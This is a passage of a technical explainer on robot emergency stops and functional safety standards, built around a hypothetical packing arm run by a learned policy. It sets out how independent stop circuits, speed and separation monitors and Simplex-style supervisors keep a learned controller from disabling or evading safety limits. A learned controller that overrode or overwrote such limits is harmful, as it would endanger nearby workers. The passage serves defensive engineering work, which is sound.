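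All this depends on knowing β, which is difficult because common-cause failures are rare. IEC 61508 estimates it with a checklist, which has 37 questions about eight kinds of defence according to *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation*, by Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat. In the 2010 edition, the scores give sensors and output devices a β between 1 and 10 percent, so the 10 percent in the example represents a poor design. The checklist answers are engineering judgement, and in this example raising β from ISO's fixed 2 percent to 10 percent nearly quadruples the PFH.

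### Failures without a rate

Random hardware failures come from physical processes, such as a spring breaking or a transistor burning out. Nobody can predict when a particular part will fail, but the average rate across thousands of parts is fairly steady. Systematic failures come from people's mistakes, such as an error in specification or design that makes a system fail under a particular combination of inputs (IEC, 2025).

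On the packing arm, a worn contactor that welds is a random failure, and replacing the contactor fixes it. Suppose instead that the engineer set the SS1-t delay from the arm's braking time, measured with an empty gripper. Every arm built to that design would then lose torque too early and coast too far whenever it carried a full box at top speed. Replacing the timer with an identical one at the same setting would not fix this.

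The standard therefore requires different evidence for the two kinds of failure. For random failures, designers show that the hardware tolerates faults, that checks and tests find them, and that the calculated failure rate is low enough. For systematic failures, the standard relies on safety management, competent staff, prescribed development steps and an independent assessment.

The IEC admits that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". Its standard still allows engineers to claim that the function achieves its target failure rate if the project has met all the requirements. When they claim a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, they have calculated it for the contactors but assumed by convention that the program meets it. The convention is reasonable because the rules draw on decades of industrial experience, but nobody has measured the program's share of the risk.

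Software is the clearest case because it does not wear out. A program that mishandles an input in a given state will do so every time, whether it is new or ten years old. How often it fails in practice therefore depends as much on how often the warehouse produces those conditions as on the program itself.

To measure that frequency and show with 95 percent confidence that it is below 10⁻⁷ per hour, engineers would need about 30 million hours of operation without a failure. That is 3,400 years for one arm, or about three and a half years for 1,000 arms running continuously. The hours count only if conditions stay the same, and any change to the program would restart the count because it could introduce a new fault. *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, a 2022 mailing-list post by a participant in the revision, reports almost universal agreement that the standard's guidance on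 evaluating software statistically is inadequate, but a lot of disagreement about what to add.

IEC 61508 controls how software is developed instead. IEC's draft of Part 3, the software part, covers specification, architecture, coding, module and integration tests, validation and later modification. Each stage has tables of techniques, and the choice of techniques becomes stricter as the required systematic capability rises. IEC combines careful development with fault tolerance because, it says, there is no known way to prove that reasonably complex safety software is free of faults. Mathematical proof is valuable for showing that a program matches its specification, but the specification may still be wrong.

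### Why a trained network is hard to rate

These rules assume that people can trace each requirement through the design to the code. If the requirement is "stop when a hand enters the box", a reviewer can find the lines that check for a hand and the tests that exercise them. A network has no such lines because its behaviour is spread over millions of numbers adjusted during training. The training data serves as a partial specification, and nobody has written a complete one.

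A reviewer can still check the ordinary code that runs the network. But that code may do all its arithmetic correctly and still send the arm into someone's head because of a mistake in what the network learned. The reviewer cannot find that mistake by reading the code.

Retraining makes this worse because it can change the network's response to any image, even ones it used to handle well, so the old test results lose much of their value. In ordinary software, engineers can work out which functions a small correction affects and retest those.

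Redundancy doesn't solve the problem either. A builder could run two networks and stop the arm whenever they disagree. But if both learned from the same images, and few of those images show people in dark gloves, both may miss the same gloved hand. No checklist estimates β, the fraction of failures with a common cause, for networks that share training data.

A builder can still use a network to move boxes. This is a problem only if the network has to perform a safety function or the stop depends on something the network does.

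### The third edition of IEC 61508

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 gives little guidance on such software. Voting on the final text of the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, but that edition was still in development in mid-November (IEC, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, 2026), so the 2010 edition remained in force. The 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

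The new Part 4 defines three software technology classes, which IEC relates to "artificial intelligence". For details, the 2025 draft refers to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on AI in safety systems. In broad terms:

- Class I is software that developers can build and check with existing safety standards.
- Class II is software for which those standards are not enough, but for which developers can name the properties it needs and find additional ways to show them.
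- Class III is software for which nobody yet has a satisfactory way to do this.

The draft of Part 1 covers Class I software, covers Class II only in combination with a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, and does not cover Class III. The draft of Part 3 that BSI released for comment is less clear, because it lists all three classes without that condition. A network that turns camera images into motor commands would probably be in Class II at best, and giving it a safety function would then require TS 22440. Part 3 of TS 22440, which contains the examples of application, was still a committee draft in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*.

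The draft also allows SIL to apply to the hardware that runs software of any class. A chip maker could therefore offer a SIL 2 processor for neural networks, and a careful reader of the certificate would understand that the rating covers faults in the processor, not wrong decisions by the network.

*Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), by a functional-safety specialist at the Finnish consultancy Gofore, calls it understandable that the new edition avoids detail on AI. The author expects the subject to be ready at about the time an app can reliably tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, and considers it an open question how much statistical testing is enough.

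Gofore also reports that the new edition integrates the black channel, an ordinary network over which safety messages carry their own error checks. In a white channel, by contrast, the whole communication path meets the safety standard. The change seems smaller than it sounds, because the 2010 edition already described both arrangements and IEC's draft of Part 2 still refers to a separate standard, IEC 61784-3, for the safety protocols. The final version's list of significant technical changes to Part 2 does not include any changes to data communication.

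That list does include new requirements on common-cause failures. According to IEC, Part 6 adds ways to estimate β for circuit boards and complex chips, as well as guidance on calculating failure rates from field data. These additions could matter more to the packing arm than the AI classes do, since its stop is more likely to depend on two channels in one chip than on a neural network.

The new edition requires designers to consider malicious and unauthorised actions in the hazard and risk analysis. It sets no further requirements on deliberate attacks and refers to security standards such as the IEC 62443 series. If the analysis shows that someone could reprogram the packing arm's safety PLC over the warehouse network, the designer has to look elsewhere for rules on preventing it. The 2022 mailing-list post says the committee draft "essentially completely left out" cybersecurity, and its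 author had reduced their part in the revision over the issue. That criticism is a little too harsh for the final version, since designers must now analyse attacks, but a SIL certificate is still not evidence that a stop can withstand an attacker.

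## What sets off the stop: people and automatic monitors

The performance level or SIL of an emergency stop covers everything from the button to the motor, but not the person who presses the button. That person's response usually takes longer than everything the hardware does afterwards, so machines also need monitors that stop them without waiting for a person.

### How long people take

*A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements* (Helander, Karwan and Etherton, 1987) divides the response into perception, decision and hand movement. Perception typically takes 0.05 to 0.2 seconds. In the decision stage, a person may mistakenly let a dangerous movement continue or stop a harmless one. Someone under pressure to keep the line moving will wait for stronger evidence before pressing the stop, and so will miss more real dangers.

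Helander and colleagues cite a 1984 experiment by Sugimoto and colleagues, in which people pressed a button to raise a robot arm and the arm moved toward them instead. On average, people pressed stop after 0.53 seconds. A response two standard deviations slower than average took 1.42 seconds. In Helander and colleagues' pilot study, nine men watched an arm that they knew would sometimes overshoot its target, and they responded in 0.25 to 0.4 seconds.

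Fukaya (1993), in *Evaluation of Danger Perception Ability by Tactile Sense of the Aged*, measured how fast people reacted when a robot they were touching suddenly started. They took 0.39 seconds with a hand at the stop button, 0.72 seconds with the hand away from it, and 0.92 seconds with the hand away while reading a book. When people could only hear the robot, they missed 30 to 50 percent of the starts.

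The table shows how far a tool moving at 1 metre per second travels in these times. The last column adds the 0.15 metres that the packing arm needs to brake to a stop from that speed.

| Situation | Response time | Distance before the press | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden start, hand at the button | 0.39 s | 0.39 m | 0.54 m |
| Arm moves the wrong way, average response | 0.53 s | 0.53 m | 0.68 m |
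| Sudden start, hand away from the button | 0.72 s | 0.72 m | 0.87 m |
| Sudden start, hand away and reading | 0.92 s | 0.92 m | 1.07 m |
| Arm moves the wrong way, slow response | 1.42 s | 1.42 m | 1.57 m |

If the arm starts half a metre from someone's head, even the fastest person listed in the table presses the stop too late. The emergency stop is more useful for halting slow movements, or for keeping an arm that has already hit someone from doing further harm.

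People in a warehouse would probably take longer than this to react. Fukaya's participants knew that the robot would start and had only one possible response. A learned policy's mistakes can also look like normal work at first. Krüger, Tanneberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mirror Eyes*, asked 33 people to say "stop" when a robot controlled by a large language model did the wrong thing. When it reached for the wrong object, they spoke on average 5.5 seconds after the action began, or 4.7 seconds if the robot's screen eyes showed an image of what it was looking at. These times include a period before the mistake was visible. But people who seemed to notice the mistake early, from the robot's gaze, typically still waited until the arm's movement confirmed it.

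In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), experienced operators gave a mobile robot more time than novices did to recover from problems before intervening. One participant waited 10 to 20 seconds when the robot got stuck against a wall, because it sometimes freed itself. Waiting is sensible with a harmless robot, but supervisors who are used to a policy recovering from most of its mistakes may also hesitate when it doesn't recover. Boredom adds to the problem, and *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) links it to passively monitoring autonomous systems.

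People also need practice using the stop button. *Somatic Safety* (2025) describes a dancer performing with a robot while a second person held a red button. The button holder stopped the robot, but said afterwards that she had been afraid she hadn't pressed the button properly and had worried about interrupting the dancer's fun.

### Where to put the button

Helander and colleagues estimate the time for the hand movement with Fitts's law, a formula for how long people take to hit a target:

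time = I × log₂(D / S + 0.5)

D is the distance to the button, S is its size, and I is a constant of about 0.07 to 0.12 seconds. With I at 0.1, a person needs 0.37 seconds to hit a 4-centimetre button half a metre away and 0.47 seconds to hit one a metre away. If the button is three metres away, the person also has to walk, which takes almost two seconds at 1.6 metres per second. Putting a button where people already stand therefore helps much more than making it bigger.

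On a handheld pendant, the position of the stop button makes only a small difference to how quickly a person can reach it. Collins (1989), in *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants*, timed twelve men as they moved a hand from a touch pad to buttons in ten positions. Average times ranged from 0.11 to 0.17 seconds. The front of the pendant was the best place, and the men reached one-inch buttons faster than half-inch ones.

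Workers must also be able to reach the button safely. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, describe a worker who reached under an automated guided vehicle for a safety switch. The wheel moved and ran over the worker's hand. The packing arm's buttons should be outside the arm's reach, with one near where workers free jammed cartons.

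### Enabling devices

Unlike an emergency stop button, which a person presses to stop the robot, an enabling device lets the robot move only while a person holds a switch. The usual type has three positions. Letting go stops the robot, a light grip lets it move, and a tight grip stops it. *Operation of enabling switches* quotes a note to the American robot standard explaining that people in an emergency may either release an object or hold it more tightly. A two-position switch would let the robot keep moving if a frightened person clenched their hand.

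With this device, the operator has little to decide and doesn't have to reach for anything. The operator still has to notice the problem, since someone looking the other way may keep a steady grip. According to IBF Solutions, the device's default rating in ISO 10218:2025 is PL d, one level above the emergency stop.

Universal Robots' *3PE Teach Pendant Button Functions* explains that the pendant's enabling buttons work only in manual mode. In automatic mode the robot moves without them, so they give no protection once a learned policy is packing boxes on its own. They are most useful earlier, when an engineer tests a newly trained policy at reduced speed. Releasing the button then stops the arm but leaves its power on and its brakes open, so it does not replace isolating the arm before someone works on it.

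### What accidents and bypassed safeguards show

Lee, Shin and Lim (2021), in *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*, examined 369 robot accidents that injured operators in Korea. People were trapped or crushed in 52 percent of them. Maintenance accounted for 43 percent of the accidents and operation for 46 percent, but those during operation mostly involved something out of the ordinary, such as removing an object without properly stopping the robot, as the packing arm's worker does with a jammed carton. Lee and colleagues name unsafe behaviour as the direct cause of 237 accidents, but a machine that is slow to stop and restart encourages such behaviour.

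*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) found 77 robot accidents in US reports of severe injuries from 2015 to 2022. The injuries from stationary robots were mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. A bystander has little chance of preventing an amputation by pressing a button. However, injury records cannot show how often emergency stops work, because there is no injury to report when someone presses the button in time.

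People also bypass the safeguards that are meant to make the button unnecessary. In the survey behind DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* (2024), 839 respondents, mostly safety professionals, estimated that safeguards are bypassed on 27 percent of machines, and permanently on 10 percent. This happened most often when people were finding and clearing faults. About half of the respondents said that a superior had known of a case, and a quarter knew of a resulting accident. The exact percentages deserve caution because they are estimates rather than inspection results, and DGUV reached the respondents through trade fairs, journals and social media. The difference between companies is more informative. Respondents put the share of machines with bypassed safeguards at 33 percent where managers tolerated bypassing and 23 percent elsewhere.

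Workers misuse the emergency stop when they use it as an off switch. Under the old limit, mechanical failure of the button could be disregarded for up to 6,050 operations, which ten presses a day would reach in 20 months. Frequent use may also teach people that a pressed button signals a routine pause rather than an emergency. The normal stop that ISO 10218:2025 requires gives workers a safe alternative, but only if it is at least as easy to reach as the emergency stop.

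### Monitors that need no person

Automatic monitors trigger a protective stop when a measured value crosses a limit. Four kinds are common on robots.

| Monitor | What triggers the stop | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The arm or tool moves too fast | A slow movement that crushes someone |
| Position | A joint or the tool leaves its permitted range | Any danger inside that range |
| Force | The arm pushes too hard against something | Injury from a sharp tool at low force |
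| Separation | A person is too close for the arm to stop in time | People whom the sensors do not detect |

The best-known speed limit is 250 millimetres per second, the maximum for reduced speed in ISO 10218:2025. Helander and colleagues called the same figure "clearly arbitrary" in 1987. An arm at that speed travels 36 centimetres during the slow response of 1.42 seconds, but someone teaching a robot may have their face only 20 to 30 centimetres away. A Japanese recommendation of 140 millimetres per second reduced the distance travelled to 20 centimetres. In *A study of human performance*, Beauchamp (1989) recommended 170 millimetres per second for robots without a dead-man switch, which stops the robot when the person lets go. Beauchamp also found that the arm travelled further before people responded if the light was dim or the movement began at the edge of their vision. The enabling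 device addresses much of this criticism because the person no longer has to find a button.

Position limits keep the arm out of places it should never enter. On some Epson robots, an arm that exceeds a speed or position limit stops in the same time and distance as it does in an emergency stop, according to *Stopping Time and Stopping Distance at Emergency Stop*.

Force monitoring allows contact but limits how hard it can be. ISO 10218:2025 distinguishes between contact that traps a body part and contact that only pushes it away. It limits pressure as well as force, because a sharp edge concentrates even a small force on a small area. The German Aerospace Center tested a lightweight robot with tools such as knives and screwdrivers on animal tissue and artificial skin. The tools penetrated deep into soft tissue when the robot ran without collision detection, according to *A new integrated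 hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration*. A force limit suits a padded gripper much better than a knife, because the monitor reacts only after contact has begun.

Separation monitoring continuously compares the distance to a person with the distance needed to stop the arm safely. Suppose someone walks toward the packing arm at 1.6 metres per second, and the sensors and drives take 0.1 seconds to react. If the arm is moving at 2 metres per second, it takes 0.3 seconds to stop, including that reaction time. The person covers 0.48 metres in that time and the arm 0.4, so the stop has to begin when they are at least 0.88 metres apart. If the arm is moving at 1 metre per second, 0.47 metres is enough. Designers add allowances to these distances, as they do for a light curtain. The arm can work fast when nobody is near and slow down as someone approaches, instead of stopping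 whenever a person enters the area.

### Checking a policy without understanding it

Whether a learned policy avoids people depends on its training examples. *HABIT* (2026) describes a robot that sorted waste beside a person. In the early demonstrations, the robot's operators paused when the person approached, and the policy trained on these demonstrations "frequently collided with the human". After the operators began to move the robot back instead, the new policy learned to retreat.

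A speed monitor works the same way whatever the policy has learned. A separate safety controller reads the position sensors in the joints, calculates the tool's speed and compares it with a fixed limit. It does not use the camera images or the network's output. Engineers can test it with a few known movements, and the test remains valid after the network is retrained, as long as the arm, its load and its stopping performance stay the same.

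Suppose the packing arm has a limit of 1 metre per second and the policy suddenly accelerates it at 10 m/s². With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, the arm reaches 2 metres per second and then brakes, travelling 0.35 metres after it crosses the limit. If the stop depends on a person who takes 0.72 seconds, the arm reaches its top speed of 3 metres per second and travels about 2.7 metres, which is almost half a turn for the end of a one-metre arm.

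A speed limit also allows the position limit to be set closer to a walkway. An arm that can move at 3 metres per second needs up to 0.75 metres to stop, so its position limit has to be at least that far from the walkway. The speed limit reduces this distance to 0.35 metres.

But a monitor with fixed limits can detect a hazard only through the quantities it measures. The policy could set a heavy box down on someone's hand without exceeding its speed or position limits, and a force monitor might react only after the box had broken a finger. Tighter limits reduce this risk but make the arm slower and stop it more often, which gives workers a reason to bypass them. The designer has to choose limits within which any movement is safe, not just the movements the policy usually makes.

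### Learned triggers

A camera model that detects people can also trigger a stop, and it could catch cases that simpler sensors miss. For example, a light curtain across an entrance detects someone walking in, but not someone already standing behind the robot. *Novel Robotic Arm Working-Area AI Protection System* proposes an AI monitor for the space around an arm. It describes the death in 1984 of an operator with 15 years' experience, whom a robot pinned between its rear end and a steel safety bar. A camera above the robot might have detected the operator. *Survey on embodied AI for industry* also calls for robots that predict where people will move and slow down, change course or stop in time.

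In the German survey, 72 percent of safety professionals chose "intelligent safeguards" as a way to prevent bypassing, more than chose any other answer. DGUV includes among these safeguards cameras that can distinguish people from machinery. Such cameras could let a carton through without stopping the arm.

The objection is that nobody yet knows how often such a model will miss a person. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) argues that giving a model a particular task can make it omit unexpected hazards it would otherwise report, and that people who trust the model would have trouble noticing. A model trained to find standing workers might miss one lying on the floor, who most needs the machine to stop.

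False alarms are also a problem. A model that checks ten images a second around the clock processes 864,000 a day, so even one false alarm per million images stops the arm almost daily. The builder could require five images in a row to show a person, but that delays the stop by about 0.4 seconds, during which an arm moving at 1 metre per second travels 40 centimetres.

A builder can still get some of the benefit by connecting the model so that it can only add stops:

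stop = rated trigger OR learned trigger

If a model can trigger a stop but cannot overrule the light curtain, the curtain still works as before when the model misses someone. If the model could overrule the curtain after identifying an object as a carton, one wrong classification could disable a rated safeguard. Similarly, learned predictors of whether a humanoid can still stop safely may trigger an earlier stop but should not be able to delay one.

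The survey respondents wanted safeguards that interrupt work less often, but under this rule the model can only add stops. Letting cartons through safely requires a person detector with its own rating, which a network would probably have to get through a route such as ISO/IEC TS 22440. Until it has that rating, the designer should calculate the light curtain's distance and the stop's performance level as if the camera were not there, and tell workers not to rely on the camera when they decide how close to stand.

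## Keeping the learned controller out of the stop circuit

Keeping a learned model out of the stop circuit takes more than wiring it so that it can trigger a stop but never block one. The model might still tie up the processor that reads the stop button, or overwrite the limit that a speed monitor enforces. The stop is independent of the learning controller if it works within its specified time whatever the controller does, including when the controller crashes, overheats or sends the worst commands it can.

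### An independence checklist

A designer can check this by listing everything the stop needs and asking whether the controller uses any of it or can change it.

| What the stop needs | How sharing it can disable the stop | Safer arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | The network takes up all the computing time, and the program that reads the button runs late or not at all | A safety relay or safety PLC |
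| Power supply | A fault in the controller's supply sends excess voltage into both channels | A separate, protected supply |
| Sensors | A speed sensor sticks at a low reading, so the controller drives the arm faster and the speed monitor does not react | Separate sensors for the monitor, or a second sensor to compare with the first |
| Memory | A bug in the controller's program overwrites the stored speed limit | Memory that the controller cannot write to |
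| Network write access | A message from the controller changes a setting in the safety PLC or resets it | A link on which the controller can only read |
| Update process | One update installs a new policy and, by mistake, an untested safety program | Separate files, tools and approvals |

ISO 13849-1 does not forbid the stop function from sharing a processor with other functions, but Wen and Tan (2026), in *An ISO 13849 compatible Emergency Stop System*, explain that designers must then show that those functions cannot block or delay the safety response, even during a fault. Measuring average processor load does not show this. Any time the stop program spends waiting for the processor adds to the stopping distance, and the wait is likely to be longest when the other software malfunctions.

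If a shared power supply fails completely, a stop built on the closed-circuit principle halts the arm. Excess voltage is worse, since it can damage both channels at once. A voltage sag can also leave electronics in an untested state.

Shared sensors need the most care because one fault can both cause a dangerous movement and keep the monitor from reacting to it. Suppose the packing arm's controller is trying to reach 1 metre per second, but the shared speed sensor is stuck at 0.2. The controller keeps accelerating the arm, perhaps to its top speed of 3 metres per second, while the monitor reads 0.2. The stop button still works because it doesn't depend on any measurement.

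Teams can easily overlook the update process when the stop hardware is completely separate from the learned controller. If a new policy keeps tripping the speed monitor, the team may be tempted to raise the monitor's limit in the same release. The higher limit may be justified, but the arm then needs more distance to stop, so the light curtain may be too close. Someone other than the policy's developers should have to approve the change.

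### Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, is the best-known case of software replacing hardware protection, though it had no learning controller. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, some of them fatal.

The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. For electrons it used a weak beam, which magnets spread over the treatment area. For X-rays it fired a beam about a hundred times stronger at a metal target. A turntable moved the right equipment into place. The great danger was that the strong beam would fire with no target in front of it. On the earlier Therac-20, independent circuits and mechanical interlocks protected against this. AECL did not duplicate all of them on the Therac-25 and relied more on software.

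In Tyler, Texas, in 1986, an operator selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry to electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and part of the program did not register the correction because it was made during that time. The patient received roughly a hundred times the intended dose in less than a second, too fast for anyone to press a stop button.

The Therac-20's software contained the same error. At the University of Chicago, students entering unusual settings on a Therac-20 blew its fuses, and a physicist there traced the blown fuses to the error after hearing about the accidents. The Therac-20's hardware had prevented an overdose. This is unusually direct evidence of the value of independent hardware, because machines with and without it had the same software error.

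AECL's safety analysis excluded programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It still gave a probability of 10⁻¹¹ for the computer selecting the wrong energy, and did not justify the figure. The company later added hardware that could shut off the beam independently of the software. A builder would be making a similar argument from testing if they wanted to remove the packing arm's speed monitor because the policy had never tripped it.

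### Two channels on one chip

Wen and Tan see a trend toward moving safety functions onto powerful chips that also do other work. Their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, supported by Volvo Group, tests how far an emergency stop for autonomous vehicles can follow this trend. Their prototype puts both channels on one chip. Channel A runs on a built-in processor core, and channel B runs on a processor made from programmable logic, the part of the chip whose circuits engineers define by loading a configuration.

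Each channel reads the button through its own inputs and independently determines whether to stop. Every 5 milliseconds it sends the other channel a short message with its status, a sequence number and a checksum. If valid messages stop arriving, or the two channels disagree for 30 milliseconds, the channel that detects the problem enters an error state. Each channel also keeps two copies of its safety variables, compares them every millisecond, and regularly checks that its program has not changed. A watchdog timer restarts a channel that hangs for 50 milliseconds.

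Wen and Tan disconnected inputs and injected faults through software, and the prototype entered the error state each time. The disconnected inputs are the stronger evidence, because most of the software commands set the fault flag directly and so tested how the channel reacts to a detected fault, not whether it can detect one. The thesis reports no tests with physical faults inside the chip, or with a heavy computing load beside the stop, as a learned policy would create.

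The thesis claims PL d and Category 3, based on these figures:

| Measure | Channel A | Channel B |
|---|---|---|
| MTTF<sub>D</sub> before the 100-year cap | 116,962 years | 1,863 years |
| Diagnostic coverage of the logic | 90% | 80% |
| Diagnostic coverage overall | 96% | 93% |
| Common-cause score (both channels together) | 80 | 80 |

The common-cause score is the weakest of these. It includes 25 points for protection against electromagnetic interference, although nobody tested the prototype for this. Wen and Tan award the points for measures they expect in a finished vehicle. Without those points, the score is 55, below the minimum of 65.

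The overall coverage has a similar problem. It is a plain average of input, logic and output, and it counts the output at 99 percent even though the prototype drives only indicator lamps. If the output counted as zero, the average would fall to 63 percent for channel A and just under 60 percent for channel B. ISO 13849-1 treats anything below 60 percent as no coverage.

Sharing a chip does not by itself rule out PL d. Even if a quarter of each channel's dangerous failures also disabled the other channel, the rough formula for two channels would give a PFH of about 3 × 10⁻⁷, which is within PL d. But that figure covers only random failures. In this family of chips, channel A's side of the chip loads channel B's configuration at start-up, so one faulty update could disable both. Wen and Tan also point out that comparing the channels cannot reveal a fault that affects both in the same way, such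 as a disturbance in their shared power supply.

A builder who adds the missing output stage should also make sure that the motor circuit allows movement only while both channels are sending a "healthy" signal and neither is sending a stop request. In the error state, a channel withdraws both signals. If the motor circuit responded only to the stop request, a fault detected during an emergency stop would cancel the stop.

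### What ISO/IEC TR 5469 recommends

ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, the technical report on AI to which the draft third edition of IEC 61508 refers, gives guidance and sets no binding requirements. India has adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It covers three uses of AI:

- AI can work inside a safety function, such as a camera network that detects people and triggers a protective stop.
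- AI can control equipment while safety functions without AI keep people safe, as on the packing arm.
- AI can help engineers design a safety function, for example by writing part of the safety PLC's program.

In the third use, the machine contains no AI, but a mistake by the model can still end up in both channels if reviewers miss it.

TR 5469 sorts applications into usage levels. Level A covers AI inside the safety-related system, and level B covers AI used only to develop that system. Level C covers AI that is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. Level D covers AI that has no effect on the safety function because the designer has separated the two and controlled the AI's behaviour.

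The levels matter most for Class III software, which does not yet have adequate safety methods. TR 5469 identifies no suitable way to use it at levels A to C. At level D, designers can apply the existing safety standards whatever the software's class, and the AI may keep learning in service. A builder who keeps a network fully separate therefore does not have to show that the network is safe, which may currently be impossible.

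The packing arm's policy might not qualify for level D, though. TR 5469's example of level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. A policy that trips the speed monitor every five minutes does this, and it wears out the contactors that the emergency stop also needs. The designer would have a better case for level D after calculating the contactors' reliability at the highest switching rate the hardware allows.

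TR 5469 mentions a hypervisor, software that divides one computer among several programs, as an example of separation. A hypervisor can protect the stop's memory and computing time, but the stop still shares a chip and a power supply with the network, and it also depends on the hypervisor.

Clause 10.2 of the Bureau of Indian Standards text covers how to design a system that stays safe when the AI fails. It describes this as preferable to only improving the AI and gives three options, which designers can combine.

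One option is a fallback without AI, either a simpler controller or just switching off the power. A monitor decides when to switch to it. It can check whether the AI's inputs look unlike its training data, whether its outputs cross a known boundary, or whether its internal signals suggest uncertainty. The output check is the easiest to trust. Simple limits on the inputs are unlikely to reveal gaps in the training data, and a network can be wrong even when its internal signals indicate high confidence. On a moving machine, the monitor also has to switch early enough for the fallback to bring the machine to a safe state. If the monitor itself uses AI, the designer has to justify how independent it is of the AI it monitors.

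The second option is a supervisor that restricts the AI to safe actions. If the limits are too tight, the AI does little more than follow them, and there is no point in using it. Limits that apply only to the latest command may fail to account for the machine's momentum. TR 5469 therefore suggests barrier functions, a mathematical method for proving that a system will stay inside a given region as long as its commands stay within stated bounds.

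The third option is to run several models and compare or combine their results. TR 5469 recommends that the models differ in training data, labelling rules, development team and hardware.

ISO/IEC TS 22440, the planned specification for Class II software, is meant to extend this guidance. The committee vote on its third part closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. A technical specification needs a final approval vote after that stage, so designers should not yet plan around its examples.

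### A hardware stop or a software supervisor

The best-known design with a fallback controller is Simplex, which Lui Sha describes in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). It has a complex controller that performs well, a simple controller that engineers can verify, and decision logic that chooses between them. Sha compares it with the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a second one based on the control laws of the older 747.

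On the packing arm, the network would be the complex controller, and the simple one might be a short program that brakes every joint. Many times a second, the decision logic calculates where the arm could be by the next check if the network sent the worst possible command. If the simple controller could still stop the arm within its limits from there, the logic passes the network's command to the arm. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over. Engineers need an accurate model of the arm, including its load and brakes, but they don't need to understand the network.

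A supervisor can react faster than a chain of relays and drives. Suppose the arm is moving at 2 metres per second and the network is accelerating it at 10 m/s². If the supervisor takes 0.02 seconds to check and hand over, the arm reaches 2.2 metres per second, brakes at 10 m/s² and stops after 0.28 metres. If the stop circuit takes 0.1 seconds to react, the arm needs 0.7 metres to stop.

| | Hardware stop | Simplex supervisor |
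|---|---|---|
| Action | Removes the motors' power | Hands control to a simple controller |
| What must work afterwards | The brakes, if the arm must not coast or fall | Processor, sensors, power supply, drives and simple controller |
| What engineers must know about the arm | How far it travels while stopping | How it moves under any command |
| What the arm can still do | Nothing until somebody resets it | Slow down, put down the box or carry on |
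| Typical weakness | Stops work, and can drop a load | An error in the model, or a fault in something it shares with the network |

The supervisor's advantages all depend on the computer running it. If the network runs on the same computer, one crash can stop the network, the decision logic and the simple controller together, and leave the drives following the last command. The supervisor also needs a rule for giving control back to the network. Otherwise the two controllers may keep swapping, jolting the machine each time.

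The builder of the packing arm can use both the supervisor and the hardware stop. The supervisor handles most problems without interrupting work, and the hardware stop takes over if the supervisor fails. The builder should calculate the light curtain's distance from the 0.1-second reaction time, unless the supervisor has its own safety rating.

### European rules for learned control

The Machinery Regulation has extra rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Under section 1.2.1 of Annex III, their control systems must not make them act beyond their defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machines at all times to keep them safe. Software-based safety systems must also record data on their safety-related decisions, which must remain available for a year.

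The European Union also requires manufacturers to set the limits of every safety function during the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules where this could create a hazard, and the ban explicitly covers the learning phase. The packing arm's policy may therefore learn a new path to a box but not a new speed limit. A separate monitor makes this rule easy to meet, because the policy has no access to the limit. The risk assessment must also cover hazards the manufacturer can foresee from the way the machine's behaviour is intended to evolve.

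Stricter procedures apply when machine learning performs a safety function. Annex I, Part A, lists both safety components with self-evolving behaviour and machines that contain such systems. The manufacturer of anything on this list must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses products. For a machine, the procedure applies only to the learned safety system. A camera network that replaced the packing arm's light curtain would probably be on the list. The builder can also avoid an outside assessment by using a network only to move boxes and keeping it out of the safety functions.

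The word "probably" is needed because Article 3, which defines the Regulation's terms, does not define self-evolving behaviour. A network that keeps learning in service clearly has it, but one that stopped learning before delivery might not, even if its developers replace it with a retrained version every month.

A warehouse that retrains the controller may also take on new legal duties. If the retraining gives the arm a new hazard the manufacturer did not plan for, and the warehouse has to add a light curtain and alter the safety controls, the Regulation treats this as a substantial modification. Whoever makes such a modification takes on the manufacturer's duties for the part affected.

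Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act also requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. This requirement is less specific than the emergency-stop clause for machinery, and it concerns the AI system rather than the motors. A careless reader might think that ending the network's program is enough to comply, even if the arm continues with its last command.

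Article 14 of the AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery to a part of the Act where most of the requirements for high-risk systems do not apply. Matching requirements in the Machinery Regulation must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP explains that, in principle, machine builders will not need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act. Article 14 applies from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems that the Act lists by purpose, such as those used in recruitment.

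Not every learned controller will count as high-risk, because the same amendment narrows the definition of a safety component. Its recitals exclude AI intended only for automation or better performance, but the definition still includes components whose failure endangers people. The packing arm's builder could argue that the independent safeguards prevent a network failure from endangering anyone, although no court has yet ruled on that argument.

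### What a learner may learn from being stopped

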